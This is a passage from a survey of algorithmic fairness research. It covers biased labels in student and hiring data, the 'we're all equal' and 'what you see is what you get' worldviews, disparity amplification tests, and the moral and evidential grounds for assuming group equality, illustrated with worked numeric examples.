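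Better labels can also remove the trade-off between fairness and performance without reversing it. In simulated data from *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022), a fairer decision rule did worse than an unfair one when the researchers scored both on a biased stand-in for people's potential (university grades might be one). The two rules did about equally well when scored on potential itself, and the fairer one discriminated much less.

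The type of bias also matters. Favier and colleagues re-examined the models from Wick and colleagues' experiments. Wrong labels don't affect the measured gap in acceptance rates, so replacing them with better ones changes only the accuracy figures. Selection bias distorts the gap too, so a model that closes the measured gap has been fitted to the wrong target. Wick and colleagues avoided this problem in one of their models by calculating acceptance rates on a separate, representative set of people, which required no labels.

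### Real students with two labels

*Real-life performance of fairness interventions* argues that the simulated labels in the earlier experiments may be too tidy. Dual-label datasets hold both a biased and a less biased label for each case, but very few contain real people. *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML* (Lenders and Calders, 2022) presents one about school students. The less biased label is a student's actual result, and the biased label is a prediction of that result by people who were biased against men. A developer can train a model on the predictions and then check how well it recovers the actual results. *Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination* (Lenders, 2024) recommends this as a more precise check on a fairness method than any single fairness measure.

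In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) used the dataset of 856 students to compare ten methods for making models fairer. They trained every model on the human predictions, varied how strongly each method enforced fairness, and averaged the results over five random splits of the data. Greater fairness came with lower accuracy, as in most earlier comparisons, when they scored the models against the human predictions, but with higher accuracy when they used the students' actual results.

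The ranking of the methods also changed, and those with the best trade-off on the biased labels did worse on the actual results. A developer who chose a method by its performance on the biased labels, as is usual, would therefore have tended to choose badly.

This is the strongest evidence that the trade-off can come from the scoring, because real people made the errors in the labels. But people guess grades wrongly for many reasons besides prejudice, so part of the difference between the two sets of labels is ordinary forecasting error. The experiment does not separate that error from prejudice.

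### Eight mitigation methods on biased and fair tests

Legast and colleagues gave up some of that realism for control by adding a known bias to real records that they treated as fair. One dataset covers 649 students on a Portuguese course, and the researchers made a second version in which boys and girls passed at the same rate. Two more datasets come from online courses at the Open University, with 7,040 and 7,632 students. In all of them, the model predicts who will pass, and the researchers made men or boys the disadvantaged group.

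To create label bias, they lowered the men's scores, added random noise and applied the pass mark again. If grades run from 0 to 20 and the pass mark is 10, a bias level of 0.2 takes two points off every male student's grade, so one with 11 fails. They also created three kinds of selection bias. In the first, they removed men at random. In the second, they removed mostly men with low scores, as if weaker candidates had not applied. In the third, called "malicious" selection, they removed men who had passed and women who had failed.

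They then trained models on the biased records, with and without eight methods for reducing bias, and scored every model on a biased and a fair version of the same test set. As theory predicts, label bias distorted accuracy and equalized odds but not statistical parity. It also did not change a measure of whether similar people receive similar predictions. Selection bias distorted all five measures in the study, though less than label bias did at its worst. Removing men at random had a negligible effect.

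The biased test was a poor guide to which methods worked. Two of the methods change a model's least certain predictions in favour of the disadvantaged group, one until acceptance rates are equal and the other until true positive rates are equal. With label bias in the data from the Open University science course, these two methods had the best accuracy and equalized odds on the fair test, but seemed to do badly at both on the biased test. Three other methods, including one that removes students' sex from the data, looked good on the biased test but lost a lot of accuracy on the fair one.

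A good model will score poorly on accuracy when the test is badly biased, as the model that predicts the truth does in the hiring example. But a poor score does not show that a model is good, since a useless model scores poorly too. Legast and colleagues found some patterns of this kind but conclude that nobody can work out from the biased scores alone how a model would perform on fair data.

The methods ranked differently under malicious selection. Giving more weight to under-represented kinds of record during training improved both fairness and accuracy on the fair test, but the biased test showed lower accuracy and no gain in statistical parity. The method that equalises acceptance rates, which had done well against label bias, appeared to succeed on the biased test but actually discriminated against women. A developer who does not know which bias is present could therefore pick a method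 that makes the model less fair.

Several methods improved both accuracy and fairness on the fair test, so the trade-off disappeared here too. But men and women in these datasets passed at nearly the same rate before the researchers added any bias, so the data met the condition that statistical parity requires.

Ceccon and colleagues had suggested that when good labels are scarce, high-quality records of a disadvantaged group should be kept for testing instead of training. Legast and colleagues found some support for this. In the Open University data, models trained only on women's records could be about as fair and accurate for everyone as models trained on the original data, even in some cases where selection bias had harmed models trained on both groups. This worked because the same features predicted success for both groups. It failed in the smaller school datasets, where leaving out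 the boys left too few records.

### How fair the better labels are

Each of these experiments treats one set of labels as correct, but some of those labels have faults. For the neck scans, a postdoctoral researcher without medical training drafted the "expert" outlines, and one of six radiologists revised each of them. Parikh and colleagues note that dense breast tissue, which is more common in younger women, makes tumours harder for both radiologists and programs to outline. If the radiologists were less accurate with younger patients, the gap of 0.0399 is wrong too. Stanley and colleagues assume that the original mammogram labels were clean, and Defrance and colleagues accept that some bias probably remains in the students' actual results.

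The comparisons are still informative because they show how much a verdict on fairness can change with the labels. Estimating how far a test result is from the truth also requires assuming that the better labels are right.

The biases that researchers add are also simpler than real ones. Legast and colleagues took the same number of points off every man's score, and the shrunken outlines of women's faces were all made by the same rule. Real assessors may react to a name, a school or an accent, and a model can learn some of these patterns more easily than others. The direction of the error depends on what the model learns, so the size of an effect in these experiments is a poor guide to its size elsewhere.

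Legast and colleagues had no independent evidence that the original labels in the student data were fair, so they relied on the groups' nearly equal pass rates. But a teacher who marked one group too harshly could also produce equal pass rates, if that group had done better work. Calling the labels fair on this basis requires assuming that the groups' true abilities are about equal.

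## Assuming that groups are more equal than the data show

Much fairness research assumes, often implicitly, that groups' true abilities are about equal. To make this assumption explicit, Friedler and colleagues sorted earlier methods by their assumptions. They found that some methods assume the records are accurate, while others treat the groups as alike whatever the records show. According to Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, the web demo of AIF360, a toolkit for checking models for bias, describes both positions from this framework to help developers choose a fairness measure.

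### Three spaces and two assumptions

The framework treats a decision as a passage through three "spaces", each a collection of people or outcomes with a distance that measures how much any two of them differ. The construct space holds the qualities a decision-maker would like to base the decision on. The observed space holds measurements of those qualities, and the decision space holds the results, which may be scores or yes-or-no answers. For example, a college might want students with grit, the ability to persevere towards a goal. An applicant's actual grit belongs to the construct space, their answers to a survey about grit to the observed space, and the college's offer to the decision space.

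Nobody can observe the construct space, so a claim that decisions are fair depends on an assumption about it. Friedler and colleagues state two such assumptions as axioms.

"What you see is what you get" holds that measurement barely changes the distances between people. If two people are d apart in the construct space and their records are d̂ apart, then for every pair:

|d − d̂| ≤ ε

Here ε is a small number, such as 0.01. With that value, two applicants whose abilities differ by 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1 would have records that differ by 0.29 to 0.31. The distortion of the measurement is the largest gap, across all pairs of applicants, between the difference in their abilities and the difference in their records.

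"We're all equal" holds that every group has nearly the same distribution in the construct space. For any two groups i and j:

W(i, j) < ε

W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that members of one group would have to move for their distribution to match the other group's. If three people in group A have abilities of 0.40, 0.60 and 0.80, and three in group B have 0.45, 0.65 and 0.85, W is 0.05. People within a group can differ greatly even when W is small.

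"What you see is what you get" assumes that the records are accurate, while "we're all equal" assumes that the groups are equal. Both assumptions are false if groups differ and the records exaggerate the difference. They can't both be true when recorded outcomes clearly differ by group, because accurate records of equal groups would be equal. *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction* (2022) makes this point about predictions of students' results.

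Hertweck and colleagues object that "we're all equal" combines two claims, that groups have the same innate potential and that they have the same abilities now. Friedler and colleagues also allow a moral reading, on which the groups differ but a decision-maker should treat them as if they did not. They put all three under one axiom because the mathematics is the same, but different evidence could support each one. A work trial could show that two groups differ in present skill, but it could not show whether an employer should disregard the difference.

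### What each assumption permits

Friedler and colleagues define fairness as treating similar people similarly, meaning that people who are close in the construct space should receive decisions that are close in the decision space. By Theorem 4.1 in their paper, if what you see is what you get, a decision-maker can achieve this by treating similar records similarly. Let δ be the distortion of the measurement and δ′ the distortion that the decision rule adds. Two people who are d apart have records at most d + δ apart and decisions at most d + δ + δ′ apart. With distortions of 0.01 and 0.02, applicants whose abilities differ by 0.05 receive scores that differ by at most 0.08.

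The guarantee does not hold if the assumption is false. When prejudiced assessors give two equally able applicants records that are 0.40 apart, a rule that follows the records closely will give them scores about 0.40 apart. Even with accurate records, the guarantee is useful for scores but not for yes-or-no decisions. With a cut-off of 0.70, applicants who score 0.699 and 0.701 get opposite decisions.

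For groups, the framework has a separate goal called non-discrimination. It compares how much a process changes the distances between groups with how much it changes the distances within them:

group skew = change in distances between groups / change in distances within groups

A process is non-discriminatory if the group skew between the construct space and the decision space stays below a chosen limit. If the "we're all equal" assumption holds, a decision-maker can achieve this by giving every group nearly the same distribution of decisions (Theorem 4.3).

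The proof is short. Suppose the groups are at most ε apart in the construct space and at most ε′ apart in the decision space. Both distances then lie between zero and the larger of ε and ε′, so they cannot differ from each other by more than that larger number. This limits the top of the fraction. The bottom is at least η, a small amount of random noise that the researchers add to avoid dividing by zero. Therefore:

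group skew ≤ max(ε, ε′) / η

This proof does not use the observed space, so the result holds however badly the measurement distorted the records. This makes the equality assumption attractive to a developer with biased data. For example, if half of each group really is qualified, a hiring firm can compare acceptance rates without knowing which of its labels are wrong.

The theorem's guarantee applies to groups, not to their individual members. A decision-maker could still accept qualified people from one group and unqualified people from another, an objection Hardt and colleagues raised to statistical parity.

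### When a real gap is exaggerated

Friedler and colleagues also consider the case where groups really differ but measurement exaggerates the difference. In the hiring example, the records show 500 qualified applicants in group A and 300 in group B. Suppose 400 people in B are actually qualified, and the assessors missed 100 of them.

A firm that follows the records accepts 500 people from A and 300 from B, which harms group B because 100 qualified people in it are rejected. If the firm assumes instead that the groups are equal, it might accept 450 from each. Even if it could pick the best people in each group, this would harm group A, because the firm would reject 50 qualified people in A and accept 50 unqualified people in B.

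Friedler and colleagues conclude that a decision-maker has to choose a method that suits an explicit view of the world. They also claim, too strongly by their own definition, that when measurement is biased, only methods that treat groups equally achieve non-discrimination. In this example, accepting 50% of A and 40% of B would preserve the true gap exactly, while equal rates would erase it. As Hertweck and colleagues read the argument, statistical parity is guaranteed to avoid discrimination under biased measurement only if the groups are equal in the construct space.

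### Putting part of the gap down to mismeasurement

A developer can therefore assume that a recorded gap is partly real. Let s be the share of the gap that comes from mismeasurement. If the records are right about group A, and their only mistakes in group B are qualified people marked as unqualified, then:

true base rate of B = 30% + s × 20 percentage points

The model that copies the records accepts 300 people from B, all of them qualified. It should have accepted 300 + 200s.

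| Share of the gap due to mismeasurement (s) | True base rate, B | True gap between the groups | Qualified people in B whom the copying model finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 20 points | 100% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 10 points | 75% |
| 1 | 50% | 0 points | 60% |

The top row assumes full trust in the records, and the bottom row assumes full equality between groups. The copying model's true positive rate falls by 25 points between s = 0 and s = 0.5, but by only 15 more between s = 0.5 and s = 1, so even a developer who is nearly sure of the records should take the remaining doubt seriously.

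The share s does not show which group's records are wrong. Suppose the assessors judged everyone in B correctly but recorded 200 unqualified people in A as qualified. The true base rate is then 30% in both groups, and s is again 1. The copying model now accepts every qualified person in both groups, but it also accepts 29% of the unqualified people in A and none in B. The unfairness is now in the false positive rate instead of the true positive rate. Accepting more people from B would be the wrong remedy, because the firm already accepts every qualified person in B.

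### A fairness measure for partial equality

Yeom and Tschantz (2021), in *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews*, turn partial equality into a test. They apply the three spaces to the outcome a model predicts, so the construct is the true label, the observation is the recorded label and the decision is the model's prediction. They define the axiom "we're all equal" to mean that the true label is independent of group, and the axiom "what you see is what you get" to mean that every recorded label matches the true label.

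They then define a kind of discrimination called disparity amplification. For yes-or-no predictions, a model amplifies disparity if:

|acceptance rate of A − acceptance rate of B| > |true base rate of A − true base rate of B|

Under this criterion, a gap in decisions is acceptable if it is no larger than the true gap. The true gap is usually impossible to measure, so the criterion is not itself a practical test. Yeom and Tschantz use it to decide which practical test suits which assumption. A test is suitable if no model that passes it amplifies disparity, and if a model that predicted every true label would pass.

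Statistical parity is suitable if we're all equal. A model that satisfies it has no gap to amplify, and a perfect model accepts equal shares because the true base rates are equal. Equalized odds is suitable if what you see is what you get. When both groups have the same true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR), the size of the gap in acceptance rates is:

|TPR − FPR| × gap in recorded base rates

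The multiplier cannot exceed 1, so the gap in decisions cannot exceed the recorded gap. If the records are accurate, the recorded gap is also the true gap. If they are inaccurate, the gap in decisions can exceed the true gap. For example, the copying model satisfies equalized odds on the records with a 20-point gap in decisions, even when the true gap is zero.

Calibration does not prevent disparity amplification even if all the labels are right. In an example adapted from Yeom and Tschantz, half of group A and half of group B have a positive label. A model gives everyone in A a score of 0.50. In B it gives 98% of people a score of 0.51 and the other 2%, all of them negative, a score of 0. The scores are calibrated, because 51% of the people with a score of 0.51 are positive. But a firm with a cut-off of 0.505 would accept 98% of B and nobody from A. This example does not refute the philosopher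 Hedden's defence of calibration, since he argued only that calibration might be necessary for fairness, not that it is sufficient.

Yeom and Tschantz think that neither axiom is likely to be true in practice. Their "α-hybrid" worldview assumes instead that a share α of the recorded gap is real, so α is 1 − s. The matching fairness measure, the α-disparity test, requires:

|acceptance rate of A − acceptance rate of B| ≤ α × |recorded base rate of A − recorded base rate of B|

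For the hiring firm, the largest permitted gap is 20 points if α is 1, 10 points if α is 0.5, and 0 if α is 0, which is statistical parity. If α is correct, the right-hand side equals the true gap, so a model that passes cannot amplify disparity, and a perfect model has exactly the largest permitted gap.

They also work out the cost of a wrong value. Suppose the real share is α but the firm enforces a smaller share, α′. Then the average of the model's accuracies in the two groups, measured on true labels, is limited:

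accuracy ≤ 1 − ½ × (α − α′) × recorded gap

If the whole 20-point gap is real and the firm enforces statistical parity, its accuracy cannot exceed 90%. If half the gap is real, the maximum is 95%, which matches the 100 mistakes among 2,000 applicants when the firm accepted 450 from each group. Setting α′ too high lets unfair models pass. If half the gap is real and α′ is set to 1, the copying model passes even though its gap is twice the true one.

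The firm can pass the test without finding most of the qualified people it had missed. Suppose α is 0.5 and the firm accepts 100 more people from B, chosen at random from the 700 whom the records mark as unqualified. Only 100 of those 700 are qualified, so on average about 14 of the people it adds would be qualified. The firm would pass, but its true positive rate in B would rise only from 75% to about 79%. It could also pass by accepting 100 fewer people from A, which would help nobody in B.

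Yeom and Tschantz acknowledge that avoiding disparity amplification is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness. A model that avoids it can still have unequal error rates, and it may be fair to amplify a disparity that benefits an oppressed group to correct a historical wrong. In an earlier version of the paper, *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory* (2018), they offer no algorithm for removing the amplification, because that would not address its cause. They regard a failed test as a reason to investigate.

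The worldview also restricts α to values between 0 and 1, so it allows for records that exaggerate a gap but not for records that hide one. In the hospital example, black and white patients with the same risk score went on to have similar costs, although the black patients were sicker. No α in this range can produce a real gap from a recorded gap of zero.

Yeom and Tschantz suggest setting α through "social research and public dialogue". Public dialogue can help decide which capacity should count, but only research can show how many qualified people the assessors missed.

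In *Matching Code and Law*, Zehlike, Hacker and Wiedemann (2017) apply a similar idea to whole distributions of scores. Their parameter θ sets how far each group's scores move towards a common distribution, from 0, for trusting the scores, to 1, for full equality. If two groups of equal size average 60 and 50, with the same spread, a θ of 0.5 moves the averages to 57.5 and 52.5. Zehlike and colleagues also suggest choosing θ so that decisions comply with an American guideline under which a disadvantaged group's acceptance rate should be at least 80% of the advantaged group's. A θ chosen this way serves a legal target and doesn't estimate how much of the gap comes from mismeasurement.

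### Two meanings of "we're all equal"

Favier and colleagues use the same name for a different assumption. In their version, people with the same features have the same chance of a positive true label, whatever their group. The contrast is clearest side by side:

- Yeom and Tschantz, following Friedler and colleagues: the true label is independent of group.
- Favier and colleagues: the true label is independent of group once the features are known.

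Neither version of "we're all equal" implies the other. Favier and colleagues also call equal true base rates "statistical parity", which is confusing because the term usually refers to a model's predictions.

The lender with accurate records satisfies only Favier and colleagues' version. Group adds no information once the lender knows about savings, but more people in group A have savings, so the true base rates differ. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* brings the two versions closer together by comparing people on the features they would have had if group did not affect them. In that hypothetical case, group B has as many savers as group A, and both versions hold.

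The reverse can happen too. Suppose a firm knows only whether its applicants have a degree:

| | A, degree | A, no degree | B, degree | B, no degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 | 200 | 800 |
| Truly qualified | 400 | 100 | 180 | 320 |
| Share qualified | 80% | 20% | 90% | 40% |

Half of each group is qualified, so the groups are equal in Yeom and Tschantz's sense. They are not equal in Favier and colleagues' sense, because an applicant without a degree is twice as likely to be qualified in B as in A. This could happen if capable people in B had less access to university. A model that ignores group and accepts anyone who is more likely than not to be qualified will accept everyone with a degree. It accepts 80% of the qualified people in A but only 36% of those in B.

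A developer therefore needs to know which meaning applies before choosing a remedy. Favier and colleagues' assumption is a reason to consider leaving group membership out of the model, while equal true base rates are a reason to compare acceptance rates. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports that, in a lending example with biased labels, only these two of the tested approaches could control the bias, because neither uses the label.

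Favier and colleagues show that records can sometimes rule out one of the two assumptions. This requires label errors that depend only on a person's group and true label, and records that are more informative than misleading. One of their invented datasets has these recorded outcomes:

| Highest degree | Men with a positive label | Women with a positive label |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | 0 of 10 | 0 of 20 |
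| Master's | 24 of 32 | 4 of 8 |
| Doctorate | 21 of 21 | 6 of 9 |
| All | 45 of 63 | 10 of 37 |

If these proportions are exact, the women's rate is two thirds of the men's at every level. That fits Favier and colleagues' assumption if a third of the truly positive women were recorded as negative.

It does not fit equal true base rates. Random errors among the men would have moved their rates away from 0% and 100%, so the men's records must be right and their true base rate is 71%. No woman with only a bachelor's degree has a positive label, so truly negative women are not being recorded as positive. Since 6 of the 9 women with doctorates have positive labels, at most a third of truly positive women are being recorded as negative. The 10 recorded positives are therefore at least two thirds of the true number. That makes the women's true base rate at most 15 of 37, or 41%, which is still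 below the men's 71%.

In a second dataset, the recorded rates for bachelor's, master's and doctoral degrees are 33%, 67% and 67% for men, and 33%, 33% and 67% for women. These records could come from groups with equal true base rates, anywhere between 33% and 67%, but not from groups that are equal in Favier and colleagues' sense. The permitted errors can shrink all the differences between degrees within a group, but they cannot erase the difference between a bachelor's and a master's degree while leaving the one between a master's and a doctorate.

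This method gives the wrong answer in the original hiring example, because the prejudiced assessors' mistakes were all about applicants from one school. The applicants' files predict the recorded labels perfectly, so someone using the method would conclude that the records contain no errors.

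## Reasons for and against the equality assumption

A developer who disregards part of a recorded gap between groups needs a reason. Hertweck and colleagues discuss an example from Reuben Binns, in which a bank's records show women repaying loans less reliably than men. The records may exaggerate the difference because lenders let men pay late without counting it against them. Or the difference may be real, because more of the women are single parents with less money to spare.

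The bank could treat the groups as equal on factual, precautionary or moral grounds. The factual ground would be evidence that lenders were more lenient with men. The precautionary ground is that the bank does not know whether they were, and that wrongly trusting the records would do more harm than wrongly doubting them. The moral ground is that women should not lose out because they do more of the childcare, even if they repay less often.

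These grounds can fail separately. Proof that the gap is real would defeat the factual ground but not the moral one.

### Evidence that a measure understates one group

Friedler and colleagues cite research on the verbal section of the SAT, which found that its questions work differently for black students, meaning that people of equal ability from two groups have different chances of answering correctly. Suppose group B averages 5 marks less than group A on a 50-question test. On 10 of the questions, people of equal ability answer correctly 70% of the time in group A and 50% in group B. Those questions lower group B's average score by 10 × 0.2 = 2 marks relative to group A's, so mismeasurement explains 40% of the gap. The other 3 marks may reflect a real difference or a fault that nobody has found yet.

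Evidence of this kind therefore tends to support only a partial equality assumption. Researchers cannot observe ability directly, so they usually compare people with the same total test score. If every question understated group B's ability equally, this comparison would not reveal the bias.

Evidence about the same test can also conflict. In *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity*, Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich (2021) follow the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin in holding that the SAT overstates the potential of students who can afford a lot of preparation and understates that of students who cannot. But the SAT predicts higher college grades for black students than they go on to earn, which suggests that it overstates their potential, unless the grades are biased too.

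The factual ground for assuming equality needs only a modest moral premise. Arif Khan and colleagues argue that unequal accuracy violates even "formal" equality of opportunity, the view that the best-qualified person should win however they became qualified. Whether the assumption rests on this ground may also matter in law. *The Neutrality Fallacy* (2024) argues that correcting measurement bias need not count as positive action, meaning special measures in favour of a disadvantaged group. That classification would place a heavy legal burden on whoever wanted to make the correction.

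### What each mistake costs, and who pays

The precautionary ground requires comparing the harm each assumption does if it is wrong. In the hiring example, the records show 500 qualified applicants in group A and 300 in group B, and the doubt concerns 200 applicants in B, all from one school. Suppose the firm has 800 posts. It can follow the records, or hire 400 from each group and fill the extra 100 places in B with applicants from that school.

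| | The gap is real: 300 qualified in B | The gap is false: 500 qualified in B |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the records: 500 from A, 300 from B | No mistakes | 200 qualified people in B miss out, and none in A |
| Assume equality: 400 from each group | 100 qualified people in A miss out, and 100 unqualified people in B get posts | 100 qualified people in each group miss out |

If the firm wrongly assumes equality, 100 qualified people in group A lose a job and the firm hires 100 unqualified people instead. If it wrongly accepts the gap, group B receives all 200 rejections instead of half, but the firm loses nothing because it still fills every post with a qualified person. Employers therefore have a much stronger incentive to avoid the first mistake than the second.

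In medical screening, wrongly accepting the equality assumption can harm different people from wrongly rejecting it. Suppose that, according to the records, 100 of 1,000 people in group A and 50 of 1,000 in group B have a disease, and a clinic scans only those it expects to be ill. If doctors have overlooked another 50 cases in B, following the records leaves those 50 people untreated. But if the gap is real, raising B's scanning rate to match A's means scanning 50 healthy people in B, which harms the group the assumption was supposed to help. If the clinic can do only 150 scans and gives 75 to each group, it will instead scan 25 healthy people in B and miss 25 sick people in A.

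When extra scans or posts are available, a simple rule shows how sure a decision-maker needs to be. Let p be the probability that the equality assumption is right, M the harm of overlooking someone and H the harm of an unnecessary scan or a bad hire. Assuming equality does less harm on average if:

p > H / (H + M)

If missing a case is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary scan, the clinic should offer the extra scans whenever p is above 1/21, or about 5%. If the patients would instead go straight to an operation that is half as harmful as a missed case, p would have to be above 33%. So the clinic may have good reason to act as if the groups were equal even when it believes that they probably are not.

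Precaution can also be a reason to believe neither assumption. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2021), in *Proceed with Caution*, argue that people who use algorithmic predictions in an unjust society should suspend belief and gather more information when the evidence is highly uncertain. For example, the hiring firm could give some of the school's applicants a trial before filling its posts. But a firm or a clinic cannot always wait, and if it keeps following the records in the meantime, it acts as if they were accurate.

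### Differences outside people's control

The moral argument for the equality assumption rests on the economist John Roemer's view that people should be held responsible for their effort and choices but not for the circumstances of their birth. Effort is hard to separate from circumstances, because children try harder at things their families encourage. Roemer's solution, as Arif Khan and colleagues describe it, is to rank people only against others in similar circumstances. An applicant from a poor school who scored 70, better than 90% of comparable students, would rank above an applicant from a rich school who scored 80, better than 60% of comparable students.

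A college that admits the top 40% of each group by this method satisfies statistical parity. But the method treats people of equal rank as having made equal effort, so the moral argument still depends partly on a factual assumption of equality, about effort instead of skill. Arif Khan and colleagues find a similar assumption, that talent and motivation are equally distributed across groups, in fairness measures said to follow the philosopher John Rawls.

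Their main objection to judging people by what they would have achieved in better circumstances is practical. A bank cannot stay in business by lending to people who would have repaid if their lives had gone differently. They suggest a compromise for decisions that also give people a chance to develop. A law firm hiring paralegals could get the skills it needs, without rewarding every further advantage that money can buy, by requiring a professional certificate, choosing whom to interview by lottery among everyone who has one, and training those it hires.

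People also disagree about which differences are unjust. Hertweck and colleagues consider a culture whose children do better on tests because more parents read them bedtime stories. Luck egalitarians, who hold that inequalities are unjust unless people are responsible for them, would object to this gap because children don't choose their parents. Others think a gap with this cause is never unjust.

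People who agree that a gap is unjust may still disagree about how much to correct it. Narayanan (2026), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, describes how Amazon chose neighbourhoods for free same-day delivery in 2016. Amazon said it based the choice on cost and efficiency, but white residents were more than twice as likely as black residents to live in a neighbourhood that qualified. Narayanan considers this unjust, but argues that democratic politics rather than a fairness definition should decide how far Amazon must make up for centuries of inequality.

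### Two counterexamples to a simple rule

Hertweck and colleagues use two counterexamples to reject the rule that acceptance rates should be equalised if, and only if, groups have the same innate potential and the gap between them comes from mismeasurement or injustice. This rule combines the factual and moral grounds, and they think it is the most plausible moral reading of Friedler and colleagues' framework.

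In one example, every unborn child has the same innate risk of a painful and life-shortening disorder, but pollution raises the risk. Discrimination has left many mothers in the "green" group too poor to move away from chemical factories, so more green children have the disorder than "orange" ones. A treatment before birth cures it but causes migraines about once a month. Suppose a perfect test finds the disorder in 30 of 1,000 green pregnancies and 10 of 1,000 orange ones. The rule calls for equal treatment rates because injustice caused the gap. But equal rates would mean denying some green children a cure, giving some orange children migraines with no benefit, or both. Hertweck and colleagues conclude that the unequal rates are fair because no individual has any reason to want a different decision.

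The other counterexample concerns drones that rescue people from a flood. Most orange people live in a crowded city and most green people in thinly populated suburbs because of harmless preferences. A system that maximises the number of lives saved sends most drones to the city, so an orange person might be ten times as likely to be rescued as a green person. Hertweck and colleagues think that fairness calls for equal chances of rescue here, although the groups' situations involve neither mismeasurement nor injustice. They admit that this example is less robust, and that a good system would balance equal chances against the number of lives saved.

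The medical example is convincing, but it depends on everyone wanting an accurate decision. Healthy people do, because they do not want unnecessary treatment, but an unqualified applicant usually wants the job anyway. Hertweck and colleagues reply that a positive decision can hurt people in other fields too, as when a student enters a university that is too demanding. That is true of some applicants, but the argument applies more directly to medicine than to hiring.

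A defender of the rule could reply that the system in the flood example estimates where a flight will save the most people when it should estimate who needs saving, which is everyone in the flood. The case would then count as mismeasurement after all, like that of the hospital tool that predicted the cost of care instead of the need for it.

The same researchers, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), later proposed a different approach in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*. They ask what each individual should ideally receive, then compare how departures from that ideal fall across groups. In the medical example, the ideal is to treat exactly those who need it. A perfect test achieves this, so there are no departures to equalise. Equal shares are not always ideal. If ten people each need five units of food to survive and there are only 40 units, everyone would die if the food were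 shared equally, while unequal shares could save eight. But measuring departures from an ideal requires knowing who needs what, which biased records may misstate.

### Equal rates for the wrong people

The equality assumption is about groups, so it does not identify which individuals the records misjudged. The 5% threshold for extra scans applies only if the clinic knows which 50 people in group B doctors might have overlooked. If it does not know, it must choose 50 at random from the 950 whom the records list as healthy. Even if the equality assumption is right, only about 5% of those chosen will be ill, so the scans will find two or three of the 50 missing cases. The clinic would then need to be about 90% sure of the assumption for the extra scans to be worthwhile.

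The result is worse for hiring because, even if the groups are equal, only 29% of the rejected applicants in group B are qualified. A firm that considers a bad hire as harmful as overlooking a qualified candidate should therefore not hire more of them at random. The equality assumption is far more useful if the firm knows that the mistakes all concern one school.

Some methods choose poorly which applicants to favour. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (Fazelpour and Lipton, 2020) describes an experiment that used real applications to a graduate programme in computer science. A model had to accept men and women at equal rates without using their gender, so it favoured applicants whose files looked like those of women. It gave an advantage to applicants interested in human–computer interaction, which attracts more women, and penalised women who wanted to study machine learning,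 where women were scarcer.

Fazelpour and Lipton see this as an example of a wider mistake. Fairness researchers often describe an ideal, such as equal acceptance rates, measure how far a model falls short of it, and choose the model that comes closest. Political philosophers call this reasoning ideal theory. Its weakness is that the distance from an ideal does not show what caused the shortfall, whether closing it will help, or who is responsible for acting.

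In American higher education, the gaps in representation between white and East Asian students and between white and black students both violate statistical parity. The first appears to favour East Asian students despite past discrimination against them, while the second stems from discrimination against black students. A measure based only on the size of a gap cannot distinguish these cases. Ideals can even lead to policies that work against them. A naive reformer might reason that because a just society would ignore race, universities should ignore it now and abolish the programmes that try to undo past discrimination.

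Fazelpour and Lipton would rather start from a specific injustice, find out what causes it, and treat ideals as hypotheses about how to solve it. This objection is strongest against people who adopt equality as a goal without asking where a gap came from. It applies less to someone with evidence that assessors overlooked applicants from one school, who can already identify a cause, a remedy and the institution responsible. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (2022) similarly concludes that fairness measures simplify the philosophical ideas behind them, so algorithms that enforce these measures do not always distribute benefits and burdens as intended.

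### Which groups to treat as equal

The assumption also leaves open which groups to compare. Suppose 100 people apply from each of four groups, and a firm accepts 60 majority men, 40 majority women, 40 minority men and 60 minority women. Men and women have the same acceptance rate of 50%, and so do the majority and the minority. But majority women and minority men are a third less likely to be accepted than the other two groups.

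The firm could instead assume equality for every combination of characteristics. Ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 combinations, so 10,000 applicants would average fewer than ten per combination, too few to compare rates reliably. The list of characteristics also has no obvious end. Fazelpour and Lipton point out that height and weight can affect how managers rate employees even when these traits are irrelevant to the job, although the usual fairness measures ignore both.

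Nobody can sensibly assume that all groups are equal, since people who have passed a driving test are better drivers on average than people who have failed it. Each comparison needs its own justification. Arif Khan and colleagues suggest judging the moral case by asking whether a circumstance shuts people out of many desirable positions. The children of acrobats have an advantage in the circus, which may be harmless, but a disadvantage that people of one race face in almost every competition suggests systematic unfairness. The factual case requires evidence about the particular group. Evidence that a test understates women's ability, for example, does not show that it understates minority women's ability by the same amount.

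### The burden of proof

A hiring firm's records cannot show either that groups are equal or that the records are accurate, since the firm would have the same files whether the groups were equal and the records biased, or the groups differed and the records were accurate. *The Neutrality Fallacy* accordingly lists "data is neutral" among the mistaken assumptions that make uncorrected algorithms look impartial. Without outside evidence, the dispute depends on which side has the burden of proof.

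Narayanan (2022), in *The limits of the quantitative approach to discrimination*, argues that researchers have chosen the wrong default, given what we already know about racism. They usually start from the hypothesis that there is no discrimination and ask anyone who disagrees to disprove it. They could equally presume that a disparity comes from discrimination and ask those who deny this for evidence.

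He adds that statistical tests can easily miss serious discrimination. Black people make up about 7% of the workforce at the largest American companies but only about 1% of chief executives. If white employees received a 2.5% advantage in every quarterly review for 20 years, and these advantages compounded, the total advantage would be 1.025⁸⁰, or about seven to one. Detecting a 2.5% difference could take tens of thousands of reviews. The calculation shows only that small biases could produce the gap, but this is still a reason to doubt that bias is absent when a test doesn't find it.

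American employment law offers a model for dividing the burden of proof. A worker first presents evidence such as a disparity, without having to prove what caused it. The employer must then justify the practice as a business necessity. If it succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that a less discriminatory practice would serve the same purpose. This procedure does not assume that the groups are equal, because an employer with good evidence of a real difference can win. It also makes practical sense to ask the employer for that evidence, since it holds the records and can test rejected applicants.

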